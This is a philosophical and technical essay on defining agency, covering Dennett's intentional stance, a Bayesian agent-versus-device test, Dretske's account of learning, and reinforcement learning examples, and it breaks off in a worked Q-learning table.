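Franklin and Graesser's explanation of "goal-oriented" closely matches a condition that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set in a 1995 survey. Under what Wooldridge and Jennings called the weak notion of agency, an agent has four properties. It is autonomous, working without direct human intervention and with some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, which means it can exchange messages with other agents in a shared language. It is reactive, responding promptly to changes around it, and proactive, taking the initiative in pursuit of goals. A thermostat lacks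 social ability and initiative. Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would count as an agent under this definition. Requiring a shared language makes sense for programs that have to cooperate, but a digger wasp hunting alone would have trouble meeting that requirement.

In the strong notion, the system has these four properties and its designers also conceive of it or build it in terms usually kept for people, such as belief, desire and intention. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, liken the contrast to the one between weak and strong AI, that is, between a machine that behaves as if it had a mind and one that has a mind. The comparison makes the strong notion sound more demanding than it is. A programmer can store a list of outcomes under the name "desires", but the name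 is not evidence that the program wants them. Such lists can still affect how the program behaves. A stored intention can keep it to one course of action, so that it does not reconsider everything at each step. That would make its behaviour more stable, but a programmer may also have written the rules for forming and dropping intentions.

### Choosing the steps

Today, engineers who build systems around large language models often use "agent" to distinguish a system from a script. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and it can also call on other software. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang (2024), distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow code paths set by a programmer, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use.

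Suppose a payroll department uses a model to handle employees' queries. In a workflow, the model might sort each query into tax, holidays or missing pay, and the surrounding program would then run the steps for that category. An agent might be told only to find out why Maria was underpaid. It could open her timesheet, find a change of contract, look up the new hourly rate and check the overtime, even though nobody had listed those steps.

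The boundary between workflows and agents is not sharp. In one of the workflows the post describes, a model breaks a task into parts and hands them to other models. No programmer chose the parts in advance, so this model already directs some of the process. The program around an agent may also be very simple. It sends the model the results of its last step, carries out the next step the model chooses, and repeats this until the task is done or it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Willison (2025), a programmer, complained that speakers at an Anthropic conference used the word "agents" dozens of times without defining it, until an Anthropic employee described them as "models using tools in a loop".

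Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as deciding for itself how to achieve what users want "rather than following a fixed script". In its example, a traveller asks a model to file the receipts from a business trip, and the model chooses the steps. When the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the model may determine that it lacks this information and ask whether it should look up the expenses policy.

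"Script" here means steps that someone wrote in advance. A program is not scripted merely because its rules stay the same whatever the results. A model may keep the same internal settings throughout a task and still choose a different next step because the record of what has happened so far has grown.

Chan and colleagues had made a similar idea central in 2023. They called it "underspecification", the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without being told concretely how. In their example, a person writing a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. They name three other characteristics that increase agency: affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if to achieve a particular measurable objective, and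 making plans in which one decision depends on another. All four are matters of degree, and Chan and colleagues do not set a threshold.

How underspecified a program's task is depends on whose instructions count. A clerk who presses a button to pay everyone may not know how to calculate tax, so the clerk has not told the payroll program how to do its job. But its programmer has, in every detail, so the program scores low on underspecification. The hand-written chess program scores higher because its programmers specified how to search and how to evaluate positions but did not choose its moves. A program that learns by reinforcement scores higher still.

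Chan and colleagues take the idea partly from economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent, such as an estate agent, without spelling out how to do it. The goal naturally comes from someone else, and the agent's independence lies in choosing the means. The measure does not fit *E. coli*, because nobody gave the bacterium its task, and Chan and colleagues intended the measure only for algorithmic systems.

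### Definitions that exclude the thermostat

Some recent definitions exclude the thermostat because they require AI. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. This definition would cover a payroll program that uses a model to decipher handwritten timesheets, if read as loosely as Franklin and Graesser read Russell and Norvig. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. Its table of examples includes the thermostat as a merely reactive system whose only model of the room is implicit in its design.

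*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) counts a system as an agent only if it deliberates using a model of the world. It accepts that thermostats and cells are "agent-like" in a broad, metaphorical sense, but does not use that sense. Its definition excludes thermostats, and also excludes *E. coli* unless someone can show that the bacterium deliberates.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives more detailed reasons for excluding the thermostat. An agent must have a lasting aim, perceive its situation, judge how much that situation matters, choose within limits, and revise its behaviour in light of the results. To judge how much something matters, the system must draw on something it has stored as well as the present input, such as a memory or a picture of the task, and it must weigh the situation rather than apply a fixed test. A thermostat stores its set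 point but only compares the temperature with that number. It also senses the effect of switching on the heater but never changes how it responds as a result.

The disk monitor also fails this standard, as does the backup job, however long it runs. Ferreira also excludes a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations, but accepts a coding program that checks the likely consequences of a change before making it. The framework is theoretical, with no experiments to support it. Ferreira designed it for personal assistants that must decide when to interrupt someone, which helps explain why it puts so much emphasis on judging what matters.

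Ferreira classes a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an autonomous agent with goals of its own, even if its programmers chose those goals. Ferreira's classification depends on whether anyone has authorised the program to act on their behalf and can withdraw that authority. If a company hired out the same program to play for its customers, the program would become a delegated agent, although nothing inside it had changed.

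### What the definitions are for

The engineers' definitions help people decide what to build. *Building effective agents* recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict how many steps will be necessary. Agents cost more to run, and their mistakes can compound. When Anthropic studied how its customers use agents, it could not see how each customer had built their system, so it analysed individual uses of tools instead of whole agents. It therefore could not tell how these uses fitted together into longer tasks.

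Chan and colleagues wanted instead to challenge the belief that developers fully control what their systems do, and to draw attention to harms that might follow when they do not. They insist that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from people, and they do not address consciousness. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such systems, uses their four characteristics as a workable way to select systems, without choosing between the older definitions. It reports, for example, that only 19.4 per cent of the selected systems disclosed a formal safety policy.

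Lawyers need to know who is responsible for what an agent does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American statement of the law, in which agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. A fox is not an agent in this sense because it represents nobody. Kolt asks how the principles behind this rule might apply when a user tells an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Someone has to decide which methods the user has authorised, what the system must report and who pays if it causes harm.

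None of these purposes requires knowing whether a system wants anything. An engineer can choose between a workflow and an agent, and a court can decide who pays for damage, without answering that question. Economists do assume that an agent has its own interests, because these may conflict with the principal's, but they start from people and companies, so they do not have to say what it takes to have interests.

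Barnard and Simon begin with a very broad notion of an agent, as anything that helps to explain a change in some system, which includes glaciers and forest fires. They then find it hard to pick out the agents that really pursue goals. Letting the people who model a system stipulate which ones do would probably leave some out, while accepting everything that seems to pursue a goal would probably let too many in. They conclude that an agent must be able to represent goals to genuinely pursue them, and that an organism serving a biological goal is no more purposeful than a river flowing to the sea. But they admit that successful actions look the same from outside whether or not a goal lies behind them; for example, a glacier and a football player can both uproot a young tree.

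## Can behaviour alone show that a system has a goal?

A single result, such as an uprooted tree, is weak evidence of a goal. An observer who keeps watching can also try to predict what the system will do next. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour people can predict "reliably and voluminously" by assuming that it has them. If he is right, and people can predict the fox's behaviour well by assuming that she wants voles, there is no further question about whether she really wants them.

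### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores most of the physical details and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails, and only the physical stance will help predict what the clock does.

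Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent. An observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will act in whatever way would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett mostly writes about "believers", but because the strategy treats a believer as a rational agent, his test for being a believer is also a test for being a rational agent.

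Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, used a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer to show how the value of the intentional stance varies. Someone who says that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground can predict that it will come down, but not that it will follow a parabola. Newton's laws predict both. A chess program's opponent could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or code, but nobody can do that during a game. It is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and will probably choose one of the perhaps half a dozen reasonable legal moves.

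The thermostat is in between. The descriptions "if the room is below 20 degrees, start heating" and "it wants the room to be near 20 degrees" are about equally simple and lead to much the same predictions. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact to which anyone could usefully apply the intentional stance.

Dennett accepted that, by his test, some very simple things also have beliefs. In his examples, a clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed, and growers in places with late spring storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Dennett admitted that some of these descriptions were dubious or mere metaphor, but he thought that trying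 to separate things that really have beliefs from things we only treat as having them would go on forever or end in an arbitrary ruling.

However, a test that excluded nothing would be useless, and Dennett worried that his would count even a lectern as having beliefs and desires. Suppose a lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that the intentional stance gives us no predictive power here that we did not already have, because we knew what the lectern would do and made up beliefs and desires to fit.

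Dennett credits Robert Nozick with an objection to this answer. Whether the stance adds any predictive power seems to depend on who is making the predictions. Martians with an extraordinary command of physics might predict every human movement from the motion of particles, just as engineers can predict a thermostat's behaviour from its mechanism. Would people then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

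Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's finger would move as he dialled to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with much the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human hear Mrs Gardner take a telephone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts from the call alone that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate every junction and near-collision on the way.

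Dennett held that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact. That is a good answer to the Martians, but it does not separate agents from everything else, because a thermostat's behaviour has a real pattern too. We still need a standard for how much better the intentional description must be than its rivals.

### Comparing two descriptions by Bayes' rule

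Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turned that comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They left out the design stance and compared two ways of describing a system. A device description maps the system's inputs to its outputs without mentioning a goal. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best. Any system can be described in both ways, so they asked which kind of description better explains the observed behaviour.

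The calculation starts with a set of possible devices. Each is a rule that takes everything the system has received and done so far and gives a probability for each thing it might do next. Multiplying the probabilities the rule gave to what the system actually did at each step gives the probability of the whole observed sequence under that rule. The observer also gives each rule a weight for how plausible it seemed beforehand, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted average of the sequence probabilities, called a mixture and written D, is the probability of the behaviour if the system is one of these devices.

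To calculate A, the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, the observer needs a set of candidate goals and a model of the surroundings. Each goal is written as a utility function, which assigns a number to what happens, and the observer uses it to calculate the best action in each situation. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer assumes that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so they average over every value from 0 to 1. A is then the weighted average of the resulting probabilities across the goals.

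Orseau and colleagues gave the two possibilities equal prior probabilities of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

Since the two halves cancel out, the odds in favour of "agent" are just A divided by D.

None of this requires an agent to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level even without searching through future moves. Describing it as an agent that wants to win at Go is far shorter than describing it as a device, which would mostly mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary numbers.

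### The triangle and the balloons

They tried the calculation on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay in fixed places. An experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, and the calculation uses only the path it takes.

If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the next cell in that direction, which may be a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion fixed rules. The mixture also includes rules that the triangle follows imperfectly. If the triangle is an agent, it has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and the calculation of its best moves uses the whole map.

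Orseau and colleagues report the results as negative log likelihoods. Each score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the observed moves, without the minus sign. A lower score means a better fit, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds in the last column follow from the two scores.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
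|---|---|---|---|
| Circled for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, more than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Changed goal midway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

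When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, for example, the scores differed by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The odds that the triangle was an agent were exp(6.85), or about 940 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The device description was clearly better than saying that it wanted to avoid walls, because a simple rule about turning accounts for the whole path.

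The odds measure how strongly the evidence favours "agent", not how much of an agent something is. On the roundabout route the triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have done, yet the odds in favour of "agent" were about a hundred times higher than when it went straight to its goal. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. A long journey also provides more evidence. An inefficient traveller can therefore give stronger evidence of agency than an efficient one, just as many tosses of a slightly biased coin can give stronger evidence of bias than a few tosses of a heavily biased one.

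A result of "device" also doesn't mean that the observer has found a good rule. Giving each of the four directions a one-in-four chance at every step would have scored 138.63 on the random path, slightly better than either mixture. The device description was chosen only because the calculation compares it with a single alternative.

### What the observer brings to the calculation

The run in which the triangle changed goal shows how much the classification depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle set off towards one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching the first. Orseau and colleagues analysed this path with a model in which an agent can switch goals, with a probability that falls over time. When they used a model in which the agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the agent score worsened from 30.30 to 92.14. The device score stayed at 64.49, so under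 this model they would have classified the triangle as a device, at odds of about a trillion to 1.

The list of candidate goals matters just as much. An observer who had included "avoid walls" or "keep going in circles" might have judged those paths differently. Pursuit of an unlisted goal cannot count as evidence that a system is an agent, which is a problem when applying the method to a bacterium without already knowing what goals it might have.

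The weights matter too. Suppose the triangle moves right 20 times along an empty corridor, towards the red balloon and away from the other three. Averaged over error rates, the probability of 20 best moves in a row is 1 in 21. Red is one of four equally weighted goals, so A is 1 in 84. The device mixture initially gives the four moves equal probability, and it gives 20 moves to the right a probability of 1 in 1,771. The triangle therefore counts as an agent, at odds of 21 to 1, even though its path also fits the rule "keep going", which is about as simple as a rule can be. If the observer had given that one rule a tenth of the total weight for devices, the triangle would have counted as a device, at odds of more than 8 to 1.

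Orseau and colleagues show that, within the class of devices, an observer's initial opinions largely stop mattering after enough watching. If the observer considers every rule that a computer could follow, and gives shorter programs more weight, the predictions soon become almost as good as those of the correct rule. But these rules include some that describe agents. An interpreter, here a program that takes any goal and calculates the best actions for it, is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so anyone can redescribe an agent as a device by combining the interpreter with the agent's goal.

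The extra length is that of the interpreter, which stays the same however long the system runs. If the interpreter is 10 bits long, the odds in favour of "agent" can never go above 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A real interpreter would be much longer, and the limit much higher, but its length depends on the programming language the observer uses to write descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, which greatly weakens this result. However, everything may then start to look like an agent, because the time agents need to calculate the best action isn't counted. They propose penalising the length of goals more heavily than the length of devices. This is reasonable, but the observer is again choosing the standard.

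Orseau and colleagues accept all this, and call the result a subjective probability. Dennett would have been less willing to accept it, because he found it intolerable that something might be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He could still say that there is an objective fact about which description works better for an observer with given assumptions and abilities, but this is a weaker claim than saying that some things are agents regardless of who observes them.

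### Same behaviour, different machinery

Other critics think that whether a system has a goal depends on how it produces its behaviour. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation short enough to fit into an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It might pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

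A lookup table can also make a machine appear to have a goal. A machine could play chess from a table that lists a good move for every possible sequence of its opponent's moves. Its opponent would probably say that it wanted to win, and the calculation by Orseau and colleagues would classify it as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the table. But the machine only finds an entry and prints it, and no part of it compares moves or represents winning.

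Dennett would reply that nobody could build such a thing. An opponent who has about 30 moves to choose from each turn can play roughly 10⁵⁹ different sequences in a 40-move game, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. *True Believers* argues more generally that when designers try to extend what a system can do, even slightly, its internal complexity tends to grow out of control. Brains are finite and fast, so they must have some efficient way of producing their behaviour. Dennett concluded that his test severely constrains a system's insides, even though it seems to ignore them.

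Dennett made the same point by imagining improvements to a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment. He imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Dennett saw no single point in this process at which real belief begins.

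Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle, because he was asking what intelligence is and not how to recognise it. But Dennett's reply is a good one when we are trying to recognise goals in real things. Varied and successful behaviour in new situations is strong evidence that something more compact than a table is producing it. This evidence is weakest for simple systems. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, and a table that plays it perfectly fits easily on any computer. Nobody could tell from a program's moves whether it was consulting a table or working out how to win. Simple organisms may be more like noughts and crosses than chess in this respect.

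Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot simple enough to build. It rolls forward and scans its surroundings with a camera. Whenever the blue in part of the image passes a certain level, it fires a laser at that spot and then moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal was to rid the world of blue things.

Alexander then put the robot in a room with a grey projector that produces a blue hologram. The robot shoots at the hologram, to no effect, every time it enters the room, whereas a robot that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. If someone puts a lens over the camera that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist or correct for the change, and it starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander concluded that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The robot's makers may have wanted to fight terrorists in blue uniforms,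 but they did not put that goal into the robot.

This case is evidence against judging by a few observations, but it is less clearly evidence against Dennett. His test requires many successful predictions, and the prediction that the robot will attack the projector fails. Observing more of the robot's behaviour was enough to expose the mistake. Someone who still thinks the robot has a goal could revise that goal to minimising whatever looks blue to its present camera, except where holograms are involved. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means complicating a formula until it fits every data point. The revised goal is no shorter than the robot's program, so by the standard of Orseau and colleagues it no longer has an advantage over the program.

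In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai describes a harder case, another robot that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. This robot chooses its actions by their expected results, but its picture of the world is crude and mistaken, and it too will keep firing in the room with the hologram. Dai stipulated that the two robots behave in the same way, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour which of them has a goal.

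Dennett could reply by distinguishing the pattern in a system's behaviour, which the intentional stance describes, from a possible matching arrangement inside the system, with separate internal states for separate beliefs. He thought some version of this internal arrangement would probably be found in people, but he considered it a hypothesis for scientists to test, not a condition for having beliefs. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, the two robots' behaviour is enough to show that they have the same goals. But if a goal has to be something inside a system that controls what it does, behaviour is only evidence for it, and sometimes there will not be enough.

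In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggested what looks like a compromise, which is to attribute a goal only when it unites facts that a mechanical explanation would have to treat separately. When a thermostat closes its switch, Dennett can say that it perceived the cold, wanted warmth and thought that closing the switch would help, but one simple mechanism explains every such case. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single account of its chemistry is likely to cover all and only those movements. Saying that the animal wants food does unite them. Bennett's condition therefore excludes the thermostat because one mechanism explains all the cases, which is a better reason than its simplicity. However, an observer has to know something about the mechanism to apply the condition, so it is not a test of behaviour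 alone.

### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagined a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, so any doubt about the system's goal cannot come from having observed too little. The theorist looks for an imaginary world, and an event that counts as success in it, for which the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The imaginary world represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and success represents its goal.

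Every system passes this test, though the interpretation of it as an agent may be trivial. For instance, if nothing the system did could affect its chance of success, every possible behaviour would be equally rational. McGregor and colleagues also show that for any deterministic behaviour there is an imaginary world and a goal that make it the only best course. For example, the payroll program is a perfectly rational agent in a world where it permanently loses any chance of success unless it prints exactly the payslips that it does print. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

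An observer has to infer beliefs and goals together because behaviour doesn't reveal one without the other. A woman who walks past a restaurant may not be hungry, or she may think it is closed. Even an observer who guesses someone's goal correctly may attribute the wrong belief to them. McGregor and colleagues describe a case that resembles someone who thinks she has probably locked her front door but goes back to lock it anyway. Going back is useful only if the door is unlocked, so she acts just like someone who is sure it is unlocked.

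McGregor and colleagues present the result about deterministic behaviour as a challenge to the approach in *Agents and Devices*, a paper McGregor had also worked on. If every such behaviour is ideal for some goal, agents have no distinctive behaviour for an observer to detect. But *Agents and Devices* penalises goals that take a long time to state, and stating the payroll program's imaginary goal requires describing all of its behaviour. This seems a fair answer, provided the observer has some reason to prefer one measure of length to another. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework cannot yet rank the possible interpretations of a system, and that the trivial ones are unlikely to be informative. They suspect that a better account would consider the limits on a system's memory and other abilities.

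In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying any of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

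An observer can draw the boundary of a man feeling his way with a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Similarly, what counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model of the situation. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule does. An observer could also say that a broken thermostat that always gives the setting as 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have long known a general version of this problem. If nothing has any value to a system, every action is as good as every other, so any behaviour is consistent with the system having no preferences.

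Before asking whether a system has a goal, an observer must decide what counts as part of the system. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tried to find candidates without that assumption by looking for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Whole organisms are a good example, because half an organism rarely appears without the other half. Soap bubbles also fit, so the criterion identifies only possible agents, and Biehl did not define goal pursuit.

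Abel and colleagues make a good case that people who disagree about agency have often chosen different frames of reference without saying so. They have less support for their claim that the choice is arbitrary. They offer no formal proof, and they suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose a frame by how well it helps people predict or explain a system. If some frames do this better than others, the choice is not arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency. Until someone does, an observer who calls a bacterium an agent should state the boundary, goals and alternatives that the claim assumes.

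### How the seven cases come out

On Dennett's test, the payroll program is not much of an agent. We can predict what it does from the design stance, and anyone who assumes it wants to pay people correctly will predict the wrong payment when a clerk mistypes someone's hours. Dennett used the chess program as a clear case of an agent. Although its programmers wrote every rule, its opponents still do best to assume that it wants to win.

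A program that learns by reinforcement may be classed as a device at first and as an agent later. Its early moves may be close to random, and Orseau and colleagues found that a random path looks slightly more like the work of a device. Once the program earns its reward from many different starting points, its behaviour can be described more briefly by its goal, even if it only maps each input to an action. Nobody can tell just by watching it succeed whether it would keep to that goal if its actions began to have different results.

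Dennett says the intentional stance works on insects, and it predicts most of what a digger wasp does. An observer who supposes she wants food for her young can predict that she will hunt, drag her prey home and put it in the burrow. The prediction fails when an experimenter keeps moving the cricket she has caught and she keeps going back to inspect the burrow, much as it fails for Alexander's robot in the room with the hologram. It is less wrong for wasps that eventually stop inspecting.

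The thermostat, *Paramecium* and *E. coli* are borderline cases. "It wants to get past the obstacle" is no shorter than "when it bumps into something, it backs up, turns and sets off again", and it makes *Paramecium* sound cleverer than it is. The triangle that turned at every wall behaved in much the same way and was classed as a "device". *E. coli* probably has a slightly better case, since "it moves towards food" describes many different paths, but a short rule about when to change direction might describe them too. An observer can reclassify any of the three by slightly changing the list of goals or the weights.

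## Must an agent's behaviour depend on what its actions achieve?

An observer can test a system by changing what its actions bring about and seeing whether it carries on regardless. If a farmer rids a field of voles, a fox that hunts there will try a few more times and then hunt elsewhere. If someone shreds every payslip as it is printed, the payroll program will still print payslips next month. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that an agent, unlike a system that follows a script, acts because of what its actions achieve.

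The word "because" is a problem, though, since in a way a thermostat's behaviour also depends on what it achieves. The thermostat switches the heater on, the room warms up, and someone installed the thermostat because it has that effect. Fred Dretske, the philosopher who contrasted the rat that moves its own paw with the rat whose paw a scientist moves, tried to explain why this is not enough for agency.

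### Why the heater comes on

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske began with a man who goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is still a beer in the fridge. A biologist could in principle trace every movement of the man's legs to nerve impulses without mentioning the beer. Dretske asked what was left for the man's reasons to explain.

He answered by separating two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets an event off, while a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. His later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the reason it has that effect. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine visiting a friend whose garage door suddenly opens as the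 day gets warmer. The heat bent the metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This explains what triggered the door, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to it, perhaps to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

Dretske applied the distinction to a rat in a cage with a light and a lever that delivers food only when the light is on. From the start, some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. By "indicates" Dretske means only that the two reliably go together, as a wide tree ring goes with a year of vigorous growth. At first this state does not make the rat press the lever, but the rat happens to press it while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, the brain state causes the rat to press the lever.

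The light triggers each press, but the rat's training is the structuring cause. The training gave an internal state control over pressing because that state indicates the light, so what the state indicates helps to explain what the rat now does. Dretske was willing to call such a state a belief, or at least a proto-belief. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that, on his account, the state also needs the right motivational state to produce a press, so a rat that has just eaten may ignore the lever. Lockery and Stich found that this account fitted what neurobiologists then knew about conditioning, although they thought it a poor model of human belief.

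The strip in a thermostat also indicates something, namely the temperature, and an engineer connected it to the heater for that reason. But the strip's bend means nothing to the thermostat itself. The explanation for the connection depends on the engineer, who knew what the strip indicated and wanted a device that would keep rooms warm.

"Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency" (Dretske, 1999) discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant that no engineer designed. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so it must contain some state that varies with the season and triggers the change. Biologists think the new colour attracts moths once the hummingbirds have left. Dretske held that natural selection explains why such plants are common, but not why this particular plant behaves as it does. Similarly, an orchestra's policy of hiring only players with perfect pitch explains why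 the orchestra is full of them, but not how any of them came to have perfect pitch. The plant's genes would have produced the same change of colour even if every moth had died the year before. Dretske wrote that in action "the thinking must explain the doing", but what the plant's internal state means does not explain what its flowers do.

Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One answer, that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, is unsatisfying because it assumes they are not.

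### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that agents must learn, but thinks Dretske's conditions are still too broad. The main example in Butlin (2022), *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its programmers used supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers. For each picture, AlexNet gives every category a probability. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct answer and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program so that the correct category will tend to get a higher probability next time. It then moves on to another picture.

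AlexNet seems to meet Dretske's conditions. After training, some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas. That pattern causes the output "panda", and training preserved this connection because of that correlation. Dretske would have rejected the conclusion that AlexNet is an agent. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because it would have to be a product of learning and nothing artificial could be a product of learning. AlexNet is a counterexample to the second premise, since it is artificial and it learned.

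Butlin thinks that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. Unlike AlexNet, programs that learn by reinforcement are given rewards rather than correct answers, and their actions affect what input they receive next. One such program, DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A move may add nothing to the score but be the only way to reach a place where high scores are possible. To play well, DQN therefore has to learn the instrumental value of its moves, which is their value as a means to later reward.

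Butlin holds that an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive to instrumental value, the process must use information about how outputs lead to later inputs and must tend to increase reward over an episode, such as a whole game.

### Two doors and a lever

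A small example shows how this works. A program controls a robot in a hall with two doors. The left door pays 1 point and ends the trip. The right door pays nothing but leads to a room with a lever, which pays 4 points and ends the trip. The program keeps an estimate of the value of each action, starting at 0. After each action it calculates

error = reward + best estimate in the new situation − old estimate

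and adds half the error to the old estimate. When a trip ends, there is no new situation, so the middle term is 0. This is a simple form of Q-learning, the method DQN uses. Programmers usually also multiply the middle term by a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

In each round the robot goes through each door once. After the third round, the experimenter swaps the rewards, so that the left door gives 4 points and the lever gives 1.

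| Round | Left door | Right door | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 (rewards swapped) | 2.44 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 2.5 | 1.63 |

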